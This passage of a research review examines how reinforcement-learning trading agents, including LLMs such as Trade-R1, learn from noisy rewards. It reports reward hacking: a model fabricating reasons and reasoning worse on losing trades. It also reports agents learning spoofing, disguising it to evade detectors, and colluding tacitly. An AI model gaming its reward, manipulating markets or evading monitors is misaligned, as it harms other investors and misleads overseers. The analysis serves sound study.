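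Recent methods make better use of the losses an agent encounters in training. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) addresses learning to trade cryptocurrency with limited training. It builds on a form of Q-learning that continually updates an estimate of the threshold for the worst cases, along with its estimates of each action's value. These estimates can't reflect a kind of crash that never occurs in training.

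Simulated data can include losses that are missing from the historical record, but only if the simulator is built to produce them. The portfolio agent in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* calculates its CVaR penalty from a fitted model of the market, so the penalty will be too small if the model makes crashes too rare or too mild. Buehler and colleagues' method can give more weight to simulated crashes, but it can't add crashes that the simulator doesn't produce.

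Market prices offer a partial check on the agent's estimate of rare losses. If someone will pay 1,000 to insure against a loss of 41,000, the price implies a 2.4% chance of that loss, even if it has never happened. Buyers often pay more than the true odds justify, so the implied chance is only a rough guide, but an agent that estimates the chance at zero from its data probably underestimates the risk. The designer can add such losses to the simulator at about the implied rate, or cap how much of this insurance the agent may sell.

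## Luck in the reward

An agent that sells insurance against crashes looks better than it is when the record contains no crash. Ordinary records can also make an agent look better than it is, because every month's profit depends partly on luck. The amount of harm depends on whether the luck averages out.

### Noise and bias

A noisy reward varies from case to case but is right on average. The profit on the earlier loan of 1,000 at p = 10% is noisy, but its average over many loans approaches the correct 75. The reward would also be biased, meaning wrong on average, if each loan cost 20 to administer and the reward left this out. With more loans, the agent's estimate would then settle more firmly on 75, although the true value would be 55.

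Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share after a headline reports good results and bets against it after bad ones. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% a trade. But many of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the backtest (a simulated run on past prices) included trades made before the news was published. With the correct times, the rule lost 0.07% a trade. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can exploit such flaws in a backtest.

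Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out when errors in a yes-or-no reward matter. They define

J = P(rewarded | good action) − P(rewarded | bad action)

If J is positive, errors slow learning, but the agent still learns to choose good actions. If J is negative, training makes the agent steadily worse. In the paper's experiments, a language model learning to write Python programs also improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative.

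Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for any trade that makes money. If good trades make money 53% of the time and bad ones 47%, J is 0.06 and the agent learns slowly. But the test bet from the previous section makes money 95% of the time, although it loses 1,050 on average. When good trades are compared with that bet, J is −0.42, so the agent learns to prefer the bet.

Rad and colleagues treat each error as a chance event, but an agent trained on past prices meets the same luck on every pass. If a share jumped one day because of a surprise takeover bid, it jumps again each time the agent replays that day. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied fixed errors of this kind in mathematics problems. Models trained on wrong answers were 8% to 10% less accurate than models trained on right ones. When half the answers were wrong,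 several algorithms designed to cope with errors did no better than the standard one. Earlier studies had reported much less harm, but at least 16% of their supposedly wrong answers were right.

A rising reward during training doesn't show that a model is learning anything useful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), one model's training reward rose almost equally fast no matter how many of the answers were wrong.

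### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Optimising on noisy returns selects for luck, which then looks like skill. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, or about 1 for a single year. If someone tests 1,000 independent strategies of this kind for a year and keeps the best, its expected measured ratio is about 3.2, but its expected ratio in the following year is zero.

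| Worthless strategies tested | Best ratio, 4 months | Best ratio, 1 year | Best ratio, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Selection can also miss real skill. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 would beat all 999 worthless ones less than 2% of the time in a one-year test, and about 47% of the time in a ten-year test.

Real results are about this noisy. Across 26 entries on a leaderboard of language-model traders, Wang found that the 95% confidence interval for a Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.

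Each version of an agent's policy during training resembles the last, so 1,000 versions offer fewer chances of a lucky result than the 1,000 independent strategies assumed in the table. But training also moves the policy towards whatever earned the most on the data, so it can find lucky patterns much faster than random testing. Researchers then usually train several agents with different settings and report the best, which adds another round of selection.

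### A training method that adds bias

Even a reward that is right on average can become biased during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, samples several answers to the same question and scores each by

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation makes models overconfident about chance events. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a group of answers forecast 70% while the other half forecast 90%. The reward is minus the squared error. The 90% forecast scores 0.08 more than the 70% forecast when the event happens and 0.32 less when it doesn't, so the 70% forecast scores 0.04 more on average. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the better forecast gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whether or not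 the event happens. The 90% forecast gets the +1 70% of the time, so training favours it.

In their simulation, GRPO's forecasts missed the true frequencies by an average of 24 percentage points. Without the division, they missed by 0.2.

Bereket and Leskovec studied forecasts, but the arithmetic also applies to trades. If half of a group takes the test bet and the other half does nothing, the bet scores +1 in 95% of cases and −1 in the other 5%. GRPO would therefore train an agent to take a bet that loses money on average, even though the reward is simply profit. The bias would be smaller for shares whose gains and losses are roughly symmetric.

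### A language model trained on Chinese shares

Several groups have used market results to train language models. *Trading-R1* (2025) rewards ratings from "strong sell" to "strong buy" according to how the share then performs against the market. *Alpha-R1* (2025) combines market performance with a score for disciplined reasoning.

*Trade-R1*, published in January 2026, examines most closely how luck affects such training. Its 8-billion-parameter model reads a daily summary of news and market data, writes out its reasoning and picks shares. The market reward is how far the picks beat the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, over the next ten trading days, after costs. Training covered July 2024 to June 2025, and the test ran from July to October 2025. The researchers also tested the model on US shares, which it had not traded in training.

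A second language model received the passages most relevant to each pick and scored whether the passages supported the reasoning, whether the reasoning supported the pick, and whether the passages supported the pick. The reasoning score s is the average of these three scores and lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers combined s with the market reward r in three ways. The table shows what each formula gives for a gain or loss of 5 percentage points.

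| Reward | Gain, s = 0.2 | Gain, s = 0.9 | Loss, s = 0.2 | Loss, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: r × s | 1.0 | 4.5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Additive: r + 2s | 5.4 | 6.8 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| Asymmetric: r × (0.5 + s) for gains, r × (2 − s) for losses | 3.5 | 7.0 | −9.0 | −5.5 |

Multiplying a trade's result by its reasoning score failed because a low score shrinks the penalty for a loss. A model trained on this reward had an average reasoning score of 0.71 on winning trades and 0.58 on losing ones. The researchers conclude that it had learned to reason worse when losing. The model writes its reasoning before the outcome, so it could do this only when it could partly predict the loss. Badly argued trades may also lose more often, which could contribute to the gap. Under the other two rewards, better reasoning always increases the reward.

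These are the main results, averaged over five training runs for each trained model:

| Model | Gain, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Reasoning, China | Gain, US | Sharpe ratio, US | Reasoning, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.66 |
| Additive | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.76 |
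| Asymmetric | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.78 |
| Share index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | 10.4% | 2.42 | – |

The researchers say that training on the market reward alone produced a "momentum machine" that memorised past winners and invented reasons for buying them. They recommend the asymmetric reward as the best balance between profit and sound reasoning.

### How far the results support that reading

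The fall in the reasoning score from 0.90 to 0.44 is the strongest part of the evidence. Training on the market reward alone did not use the judge's scores, so the model was not trained to match the judge's preferences or to go against them. Its rate of invented facts also rose from 2% to 23%.

The high scores of the two repaired models are weaker evidence, because the judge that scored them also supplied their training reward. They may reason better, or they may have learned to write what this judge scores highly. On US shares the asymmetric model scored 0.777, barely above the untrained model's 0.774. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might have taught the model to win undeserved high scores from the judge.

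The profits are harder to interpret. Over four months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.7, and the four models' ratios in China differ by less than 0.3. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise than that error implies, because they traded on the same days. In both China and the US, the market index had a higher ratio than all four models, so training did not produce a better balance of gain and risk than holding the market. Share prices also rose strongly in both countries during the test, which tends to suit a model that buys past winners.

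In the US, the asymmetric model beat the one trained on the market reward alone by 2.7 percentage points. The asymmetric model's results had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across five runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The untrained model had a higher average gain than any trained version. This suggests that the asymmetric reward may have limited the damage from training, but not that training helped. Repeated runs also can't show how the models would perform over a different four-month period.

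The asymmetric reward is also flawed because it can reward pure luck. Suppose a share has an even chance of gaining or losing 5 points, and the model argues for it well, with s = 0.9. The average profit is zero, but the average reward is (7.0 − 5.5) / 2 = 0.75. For a share that could gain or lose 20 points, the average reward is 3. Whenever s is above 0.75, the average reward for such shares is positive and increases with their volatility.

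*Trade-R1* argues that the asymmetric formula also reduces noise, because it halves the reward for a lucky gain when there is no sound reasoning behind the trade. But it also doubles the penalty for an unlucky loss on such a trade. A gain of 5 and a loss of 5 are 10 apart in the plain market reward and 12.5 apart in the asymmetric one, whatever the value of s, so the formula adds noise overall. The paper also uses GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, and says that this normalisation removes the market's overall trend, but subtracting the group average is enough to do that.

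### Reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation?

The researchers use the term "reward hacking" for the behaviour of the model trained only on the market reward. The term is right if the model's owner wants the stated reasons to support the trades, perhaps because staff must approve them, since market return is then only a proxy for what the owner wants.

If the owner wants only profit, market return is the right reward, though a noisy one. The better result in China and the worse one in the US would then fit goal misgeneralisation, in which a habit that earned reward in training fails elsewhere. The researchers could test this by measuring how closely the model's US picks followed recent price rises.

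Ordinary estimation error is also possible. One year contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods. The researchers paired each day's news with 15 investment styles, such as looking for high dividends or companies in recovery, but this gave the model more examples, not more market outcomes. With so little data, the model could have fitted luck without learning any habit that could be called an objective.

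### Testing for an overfitted backtest

A backtest is overfitted when a strategy does well on past data because it fits the luck in that data. Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, were early to test reinforcement learning agents for this. They trained each type of agent with 50 settings and recorded the profits on data held back from training. They then split those records into two halves in many ways, each time finding the best settings in one half and checking their rank in the other. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which those settings rank below the median in the other half. It would be about 50% for worthless strategies, and Gort and colleagues rejected any agent that scored 10% or more.

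Gort and colleagues trained their agents on data from February to April 2022 and tested them on the next two months, when cryptocurrency prices crashed twice. The three agents that passed the overfitting check lost 35%, 56% and 59%. The two rejected agents lost 49% and 59%, while holding equal amounts of the ten currencies lost 48%. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents did better, but only the best one beat both rejected agents. The method can show that a choice of settings was unreliable within three months of data, but not how an agent will perform in a kind of market that those months did not contain.

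Later studies have often skipped such tests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected its results for the number of strategies tried. Of the ten with suitable data, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. One system, FinMem, was given the risk setting that earned the most during the test itself. Its designers repeated the test five times, but repetition doesn't remove the bias from choosing the setting that way.

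### Better evidence of learning

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events. They showed it each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Under standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when they removed the division by the standard deviation.

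Their best version made a simulated profit of $52 from 1,265 small bets, compared with $39 for OpenAI's o1. The market's prices were still more accurate than either model's forecasts. If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14. The profit is therefore hard to explain by chance, but chance could explain the $13 lead over o1.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on data up to 2023 and tested them on data from May 2025 onward. A forecast scores zero if it gets the direction wrong, and up to 100 depending on how close it is to the size of the move. Training on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score from 24 to 47 and the larger one's from 27 to 55.

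However, these tests included only cases where the evidence available beforehand pointed to what later happened, which removes much of the bad luck. On all 412 cases from the last four months, the smaller model scored 26, while a simple rule that follows recent price moves scored 28. The larger model scored 35, which is better evidence that it had learned something. Guo and colleagues did not measure profits after trading costs.

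A reward can also leave out some of the luck. Wang compared each decision by a language-model trader with the same decision applied to random shares from the same sector on the same day. In 91 runs of six models, the average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill. No run showed a significant gain beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. A designer could build the same comparison into a reward. If a share rises 6% while its sector rises 5%, the agent would get credit for only 1%. It would still get credit for luck specific to that company, such as a surprise takeover bid.

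## Market manipulation learned from profit

Comparing each share with its sector removes some of the luck from a trading agent's reward, but not any price move that the agent caused. An agent that drives up the price of one share beats the sector, and its reward rises just as if it had picked a good company.

Almost any large trade moves the price. Someone who buys 50,000 shares uses up the cheapest offers first, so the later shares cost more. This price impact is an unwanted cost to the buyer. Manipulation, by contrast, means trading or placing orders to create a misleading price or a false impression of demand, and then profiting from it.

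Spoofing manipulates the market with orders instead of trades. An exchange's order book lists unfilled buy and sell orders, and many traders take a surplus of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise. A spoofer places orders to mislead those traders, trades in the opposite direction, and cancels the misleading orders.

Benchmark manipulation targets a published figure, such as an average interest rate, that other contracts use to settle payments. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study the incentive to manipulate among people whose trades or reports determine the figure. For example, if a trader holds a contract that pays 1,000 for every cent the benchmark rises, and loses 5,000 on overpriced purchases that raise it by 20 cents, the trader still profits because the contract pays 20,000.

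A reward based on profit doesn't distinguish between these cases. If an agent buys shares for 100,000 and sells them for 101,000, its reward is 1,000 whether the price rose on good news or because the agent misled other buyers. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) draws the same conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. What an agent learns depends on which actions it can take and how other traders respond.

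### Spoofing as a ready-made action

In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard model a trader who moves around a small grid by buying and selling two contracts. Each square stands for a level of investment growth, and one square is blocked because too few people are willing to trade. Every honest action has a manipulative version that can move the blocked square.

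When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most squares. From one square it reached the target in two steps, while honest trading took four. Raising the cost of manipulative actions from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, made honest trading the best choice in every square. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, because it remained among the best choices in some squares even when it had only a 10% chance of shifting the obstacle.

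The researchers supplied the manipulative actions, specified their effects, and calculated the best policy directly from those rules, so the agent did not discover spoofing itself. Their result shows how a fine changes the incentive to spoof, but not how likely an agent is to start spoofing without being given the option.

### Spoofing put together from ordinary orders

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) came closer to testing that. A Q-learning agent traded in a simulated market with 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast ones who used it to predict prices. The agent could buy immediately, place waiting buy orders, cancel or replace them, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

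Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from a trader's last 20 order actions. The table shows its average score for each agent, where 1 means certain spoofing, along with average daily profits in dollars. The last column covers all ten order-book traders except the fastest.

| Agent | Spoofing score | Agent's profit | Profit per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting orders allowed | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
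| All actions allowed | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| All actions, penalty in the reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| All actions, penalty when choosing actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

With all actions allowed and no penalty, the agent learned to spoof. Gains and losses in this market cancel out. The ten order-book traders together lost an average of about $7 million a day. The agent received less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the traders who ignored the order book. The agent's reward therefore reflected only a tiny part of the harm it caused.

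The agent learned the spoofing sequence from profit alone, with no reward for spoofing itself, and each action was innocent on its own. But Byrd had built the market to make spoofing possible, and chose the actions after checking that a hand-written spoofing rule could make money with similar ones. The agent's profit also depended on the order size, which was fixed in advance. It earned about $121,000 a day with waiting orders of 1,500 shares and $24,000 with orders of 750. Spoofing also required traders in the simulation who could be misled.

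Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, ask whether real markets offer the same opportunity. Instead of training one agent, they work out the best policy for a market maker that wants profit but dislikes holding inventory. Their results therefore apply to any learning method that finds the best policy. The policy depends on the inventory and on the tilt of the order book,

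ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy at the best price, and V_a the number they are offering to sell. The book is buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3 and sell-heavy if it is below −1/3.

In Nasdaq data for April 2023, immediate purchases of Apple shares averaged about 33 a second when the order book was buy-heavy and 9 when it was sell-heavy. A market maker with shares to sell would therefore find buyers sooner if it could make the book buy-heavy. Cartea and colleagues found that, for every stock they examined, the best policy included spoofing for some range of inventory penalties. They also found that two such market makers could learn to coordinate their spoofing.

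Spoofing was more common when the inventory penalty was weak. A misleading order may fill by accident, and the resulting inventory is worse for a market maker with a strong penalty. The inventory penalties that designers add to stop market makers from speculating may therefore also discourage spoofing, though the model gives no evidence that any ordinary setting rules it out.

The Nasdaq data don't test the important assumption that an artificial tilt in the order book would be followed by as much buying as a real one. Most real tilts probably have genuine causes, such as news. If good news leads some traders to place waiting buy orders and others to buy immediately, both will rise together even if neither causes the other. An artificial tilt might then attract fewer buyers than the data suggest. This is the confounding problem again, and settling it would require observing how traders respond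 to artificial tilts.

### Profiting from the price itself

A trader can manipulate a benchmark without anyone misreading the order book. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a manipulator in a market where the other traders followed simple, partly random rules, and used deep reinforcement learning to produce some of the manipulator's strategies. The manipulator did worse on its trades, but its gains from the benchmark more than made up the difference. People outside the market with the opposite stake in the benchmark would lose.

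The set-up gave the manipulator a motive by giving it a stake in the benchmark. A bank could create the same motive by accident if it rewarded an agent on the value of the whole portfolio, including contracts tied to a price that the agent's trades affect. Rewarding the agent only for its own trades would remove the motive, but it would also prevent the agent from weighing those trades against the bank's other risks.

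An agent can also profit from price impact without a benchmark if the impact grows more slowly than the size of the trade. Suppose impact grows with the square root of a trade's size. If buying 100 shares raises the price by 10 cents, four such purchases raise it by 40 cents, but selling all 400 at once lowers it by only 20 cents. Whether a trader can profit from this gap depends on trading costs and on how much the price moves for other reasons.

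Tsaknaki and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to finish each run of 21 steps with no shares. After 500 training runs in a fairly calm market, it made a small but statistically significant profit without being given a model of how trades affect prices. When volatility was based on Microsoft shares, it made no significant profit over 1,000 tests, and neither did strategies calculated from the true equations.

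The agent also probably did not learn this from profit alone. Under the reward as written in the paper, the agent gains from buying at each step instead of paying for it, so it has an immediate reason to keep buying until the rules force it to sell. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. The reward and the forced final trade therefore explain at least part of the pattern.

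Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, used an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful policies, instead of reinforcement learning. Their agent traded for 2,000 simulated days in a market with 20,000 traders who tended to follow recent price moves. It repeatedly bought shares, pushed the price up and sold. Its average gain was 37.7%.

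The simulation let the agent trade with itself (wash trading) and raised the price when it did so. The cycles continued when the researchers removed this price effect. They also appeared when the reward was only the final portfolio return, with no bonus for completing cycles. But in a simplified version of the model, sustained cycles disappeared when price impact was proportional to trade size. The agent learned the behaviour from profit, but that profit depended on an assumption about how prices move.

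### A manipulator defined by its reward

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, start from the other end. In this October study, one type of agent is a manipulator by definition because its reward includes the bonus

κ |eₜ − eₜ₋₁|

where e is the share of its money invested and κ sets the size of the bonus. The agent also gives little weight to later rewards. It therefore gains from changing its position often, even when a trade earns nothing.

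The agents trade three cryptocurrencies at recorded prices, which their actions don't affect. They also can't place misleading orders, so the manipulator agent has no way to manipulate the market. It earns a bonus for frequent trading, and an honest high-speed trader might behave in much the same way. In Byrd's simulation, by contrast, the agent learned to spoof even though each order cost it money.

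Aldridge and colleagues report that the manipulator had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but that they lasted the longest. They base this on one training run per setting and on visual inspection of charts, and present it as a reason for later tests. If those tests confirm the pattern, they suggest that regulators should watch for unusually high turnover. The results describe the effects of a turnover bonus, so they give no evidence about how manipulation affects a market.

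### Penalties and imperfect detectors

Byrd's proposed repair was to reduce the reward for a profitable trade when the detector recognised spoofing:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where Θ is the detector's score. The other version left the reward alone and used the score to make suspicious actions less likely. Both cut the average score by at least 90%, and both removed the rare but enormous losses that the unpenalised agent suffered. Byrd concludes that the agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

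The other columns of the table make that conclusion less certain. The penalised agents earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't place waiting orders, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much as they did with that agent. The penalised agents may have found an honest use for waiting orders, or they may have kept spoofing in ways the detector missed. The experiment can't show which, because the detector is its only measure of spoofing.

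The detector had missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences in testing, but those came from Byrd's hand-written spoofer, and a learning agent can find different ones. Byrd describes earlier work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to evade a detector by making its orders look like market making.

The formula's penalty is also too weak, because it can shrink a profit but never turn it into a loss. If a spoofed trade earns 60,000 and an honest one earns 400, spoofing still earns the higher reward unless the detector's score is above 99.3%.

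A fixed fine can make spoofing unprofitable, as it did in the grid model. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) likewise finds that an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine spoofs less as the fine rises. But a larger fine can't always make up for a poor detector. Suppose an agent can choose between the following behaviours and pays the fine whenever the detector flags it.

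| Behaviour | Profit | Chance of a flag | Reward with a fine of 100 | Reward with a fine of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spoofing | 60 | 90% | −30 | −390 |
| Disguised spoofing | 40 | 10% | 30 | −10 |
| Honest trading | 10 | 3% | 7 | −5 |

With a fine of 100, the agent learns to disguise its spoofing. The share of its trades that the detector flags falls from 90% to 10%, which looks like a success, but the agent still spoofs every time. With a fine of 500, it does best by not trading. No fine makes honest trading the best choice, because disguised spoofing pays more at any fine below 400 and honest trading loses money above that. If the detector flagged only 1% of honest trades, any fine between about 334 and 1,000 would make honest trading the best choice. Reducing false alarms can therefore matter as much as catching more spoofers.

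Removing the actions that make spoofing possible prevents it. When Byrd's agent could not place waiting orders, it had a spoofing score of zero and still made a profit. But market makers have to place waiting orders and update them as prices change, so this remedy works only for some kinds of trading.

### Whether software can intend to mislead

US law defines spoofing as placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before it is filled. Under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd suggests that an agent's inadvertent spoofing may therefore not currently break this rule. The firm didn't intend it, and it is unclear whether the agent can intend anything in the legal sense.

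Even if a court treated the agent's policy as its intention, the definition might not fit. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas found that the best policy sometimes places a misleading order to get it filled, because the tilt the order creates makes it easier to reverse the trade at a profit. Such an order misleads other traders in the same way, but the agent doesn't place it with the aim of cancelling it.

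One response is to judge the pattern of trading. Aldridge and colleagues argue that regulation should target behaviour. The European regulator ESMA's definition, quoted in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024), still mentions intention, but it describes a visible pattern of multiple orders on one side of the book to help complete a trade on the other. A regulator could look for that pattern without judging intention. But honest traders also cancel orders when prices change, and Byrd gives an example in which the same kinds of action are spoofing or innocent depending on their sequence. Learning agents could also avoid a fixed pattern while misleading traders in other ways.

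The other response is to hold the firm that deploys the agent responsible. EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms for unintended behaviour and for any contribution to disorderly markets. Byrd also proposes that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors. Holding the firm responsible fits the simulations, where the outcome depended on choices a firm controls, such as the order size, the inventory penalty and the available actions. But a firm could test carefully and still miss a form of spoofing that its simulated traders don't fall for.

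The two approaches can work together, with the pattern prompting an investigation and the firm's testing determining how much blame it deserves. Relying on intent alone discourages testing, because a firm that finds spoofing and deploys its agent anyway has supplied evidence of intent, while a firm that never tests can earn the same profit and say that it didn't know. A duty to test would remove that advantage.

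## Coordination among trading agents

A firm that tests its own agent carefully can still miss behaviour that appears only when several firms' agents trade together. The main example is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication.

Suppose two firms learn that a share will soon be worth 1 more than its usual price. Every share they buy raises the price by 0.002, and each firm can buy either 125 or 167 shares.

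| | B buys 125 | B buys 167 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 125 | Each earns 62.5 | A earns 52.1, B earns 69.4 |
| A buys 167 | A earns 69.4, B earns 52.1 | Each earns 55.6 |

A firm earns more today by placing the larger order, whatever the other firm does. But both firms earn more if both place smaller orders than if both place larger ones. If they meet repeatedly, placing smaller orders can be more profitable over time, provided that a large order today leads the rival to place large orders tomorrow.

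Each agent's reward from an order therefore depends on what the other agent has learned so far. The large order earns 69.4 while the rival is cautious and 55.6 once the rival has learned to trade aggressively. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, concludes that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because every algorithm's environment consists partly of other algorithms.

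### A market with two learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to study this. In each period, participants trade a new asset that expires when the period ends. Two informed traders know what it will be worth. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A group of investors ignores new information and buys more when the price drops below its usual level. A market maker sees only the total of the informed and noise orders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

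The informed traders are Q-learning agents rewarded with their trading profit. Each agent knows the current asset's value and the previous period's price and value. It chooses among 15 order sizes and has a discount factor of 0.95. It has no model of its rival and cannot communicate with it.

The researchers compare the agents' profit π with two benchmarks. In the competitive benchmark, each trader maximises its own profit in the current period, given that the other does the same. In the cartel benchmark, the two traders act as one. The measure of collusion is

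Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_cartel − π_competitive)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The example of the two firms uses the same formulas with the main setting for price impact, so 167 is the competitive order and 125 is the cartel's.

With little noise, the agents reached a Δ of about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than competitive traders. Even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more. As noise increased, Δ fell and then rose again. The agents colluded at both low and high noise, but for different reasons.

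### Little noise: punishing a price move

With little noise, the price reveals roughly how much the informed traders bought. An agent can therefore learn to respond to a rival's large order without ever seeing it. Dou and colleagues give a heuristic account of how this happens:

1. At first, both agents mostly choose orders at random. Against a random rival, large orders do better. In the example, 167 shares earn an average of 62.5 and 125 shares earn 57.3.
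2. As random choices become rare, both agents place large orders. The price moves a long way every time and each agent earns only 55.6, so the estimated value of being in this situation falls.
3. The agents also learn that a large order placed after a small price move leads back to this poor situation. The estimate for that order keeps falling. Small orders keep their old estimate, because the agents have hardly used them since they stopped exploring.
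4. Eventually the small order has the higher estimate. Once both agents switch to it, each earns 62.5, which raises its estimate further.

After a large price move, the large order still has the highest estimate, so the agents keep placing it after such moves. This works as a punishment. If every period were like the example, earning 55.6 for ever would be worth 1,111 at a discount factor of 0.95, and earning 62.5 for ever 1,250. An agent that stopped cooperating once and never regained its rival's cooperation would get 69.4 + 0.95 × 1,111 = 1,125, so it does better to keep cooperating.

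Economists call such a policy a price-trigger strategy. To check that the agents had learned one, the researchers forced one trained agent to place a larger order for one period. That agent earned more than usual and its rival earned less. In the next period, both agents traded more aggressively and earned less than usual. Their response was much weaker in the period after that.

The researchers also moved the price by adding noise orders. A very small shock produced no response on average, while three larger shocks of quite different sizes produced similar responses, as a trigger strategy would. The most convincing test removed the previous price from the agents' state. Without it, the agents could no longer detect when to punish, and Δ fell to zero.

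### Much noise: giving up on large orders

When noise traders dominate the price, an agent can't infer from it what its rival did. In such markets, when the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively, the other didn't respond. The two agents still earned more than competitive traders because both had learned to trade too cautiously.

Suppose an agent places a large buy order just as noise traders are buying heavily. The price jumps and the agent makes a big loss. It lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate, like the lender who abandons a good group after a few defaults. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because an agent that overestimates large orders keeps placing them and corrects its estimate from the results.

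This mostly affects large orders because their profits vary more. In the example, noise orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares, which gives the price a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard deviation of profit is therefore 33 on an order of 167 shares and 25 on an order of 125. The agent ends up behaving as if it disliked risk, even though its reward is profit with no penalty for risk. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning", and they call the two routes to collusion "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

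Over-pruning also occurs with little noise if few investors ignore new information. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's true value from the orders. Informed traders must keep their orders small to avoid revealing that value, so even a small amount of noise dominates the price.

### What collusion costs everyone else

With little noise, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignore new information lost about 108. Only about 10 of that loss is due to collusion, since competitive traders would also have earned about 49 each, because anyone who trades against better-informed people tends to lose. With much noise, the agents earned about the same, but noise traders lost 20 and the other investors lost 88.

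Collusion also makes prices less accurate. In the example, two competitive traders move the price 67% of the way to the asset's true value, and a cartel moves it 50% of the way. At a Δ of 0.75, each agent would buy about 146 shares and the price would move 58% of the way. The researchers measure price informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders. By that measure, these agents' prices would be about 23% less informative than competitive ones.

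Liquidity also falls, which in the model means the market maker has to absorb more of any order from noise traders. The agents' extra profit is modest, but people who never trade with them may also rely on the distorted price.

### How the learning settings matter

If agents hold back because they expect punishment, they should collude less when a lower discount factor makes them care less about the future. Lowering it reduced Δ when there was little noise but made hardly any difference when there was a lot, which supports the view that agents in the noisier setting were not deterring each other.

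The learning rate α had the opposite pattern of importance. With little noise, collusion was strongest when α suited the speed at which exploration faded. With much noise, a higher α simply meant more collusion. If α is constant, an estimate never settles. Considering only the current period's profit, it varies around the true value with a standard deviation of

√(α / (2 − α)) × standard deviation of profit

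For the large order in the example, that is 7.6 when α = 0.1 and 0.7 when α = 0.001. Against a cautious rival, the large order is worth only 6.9 more than the small one, an advantage that ordinary bad luck can easily hide when α = 0.1.

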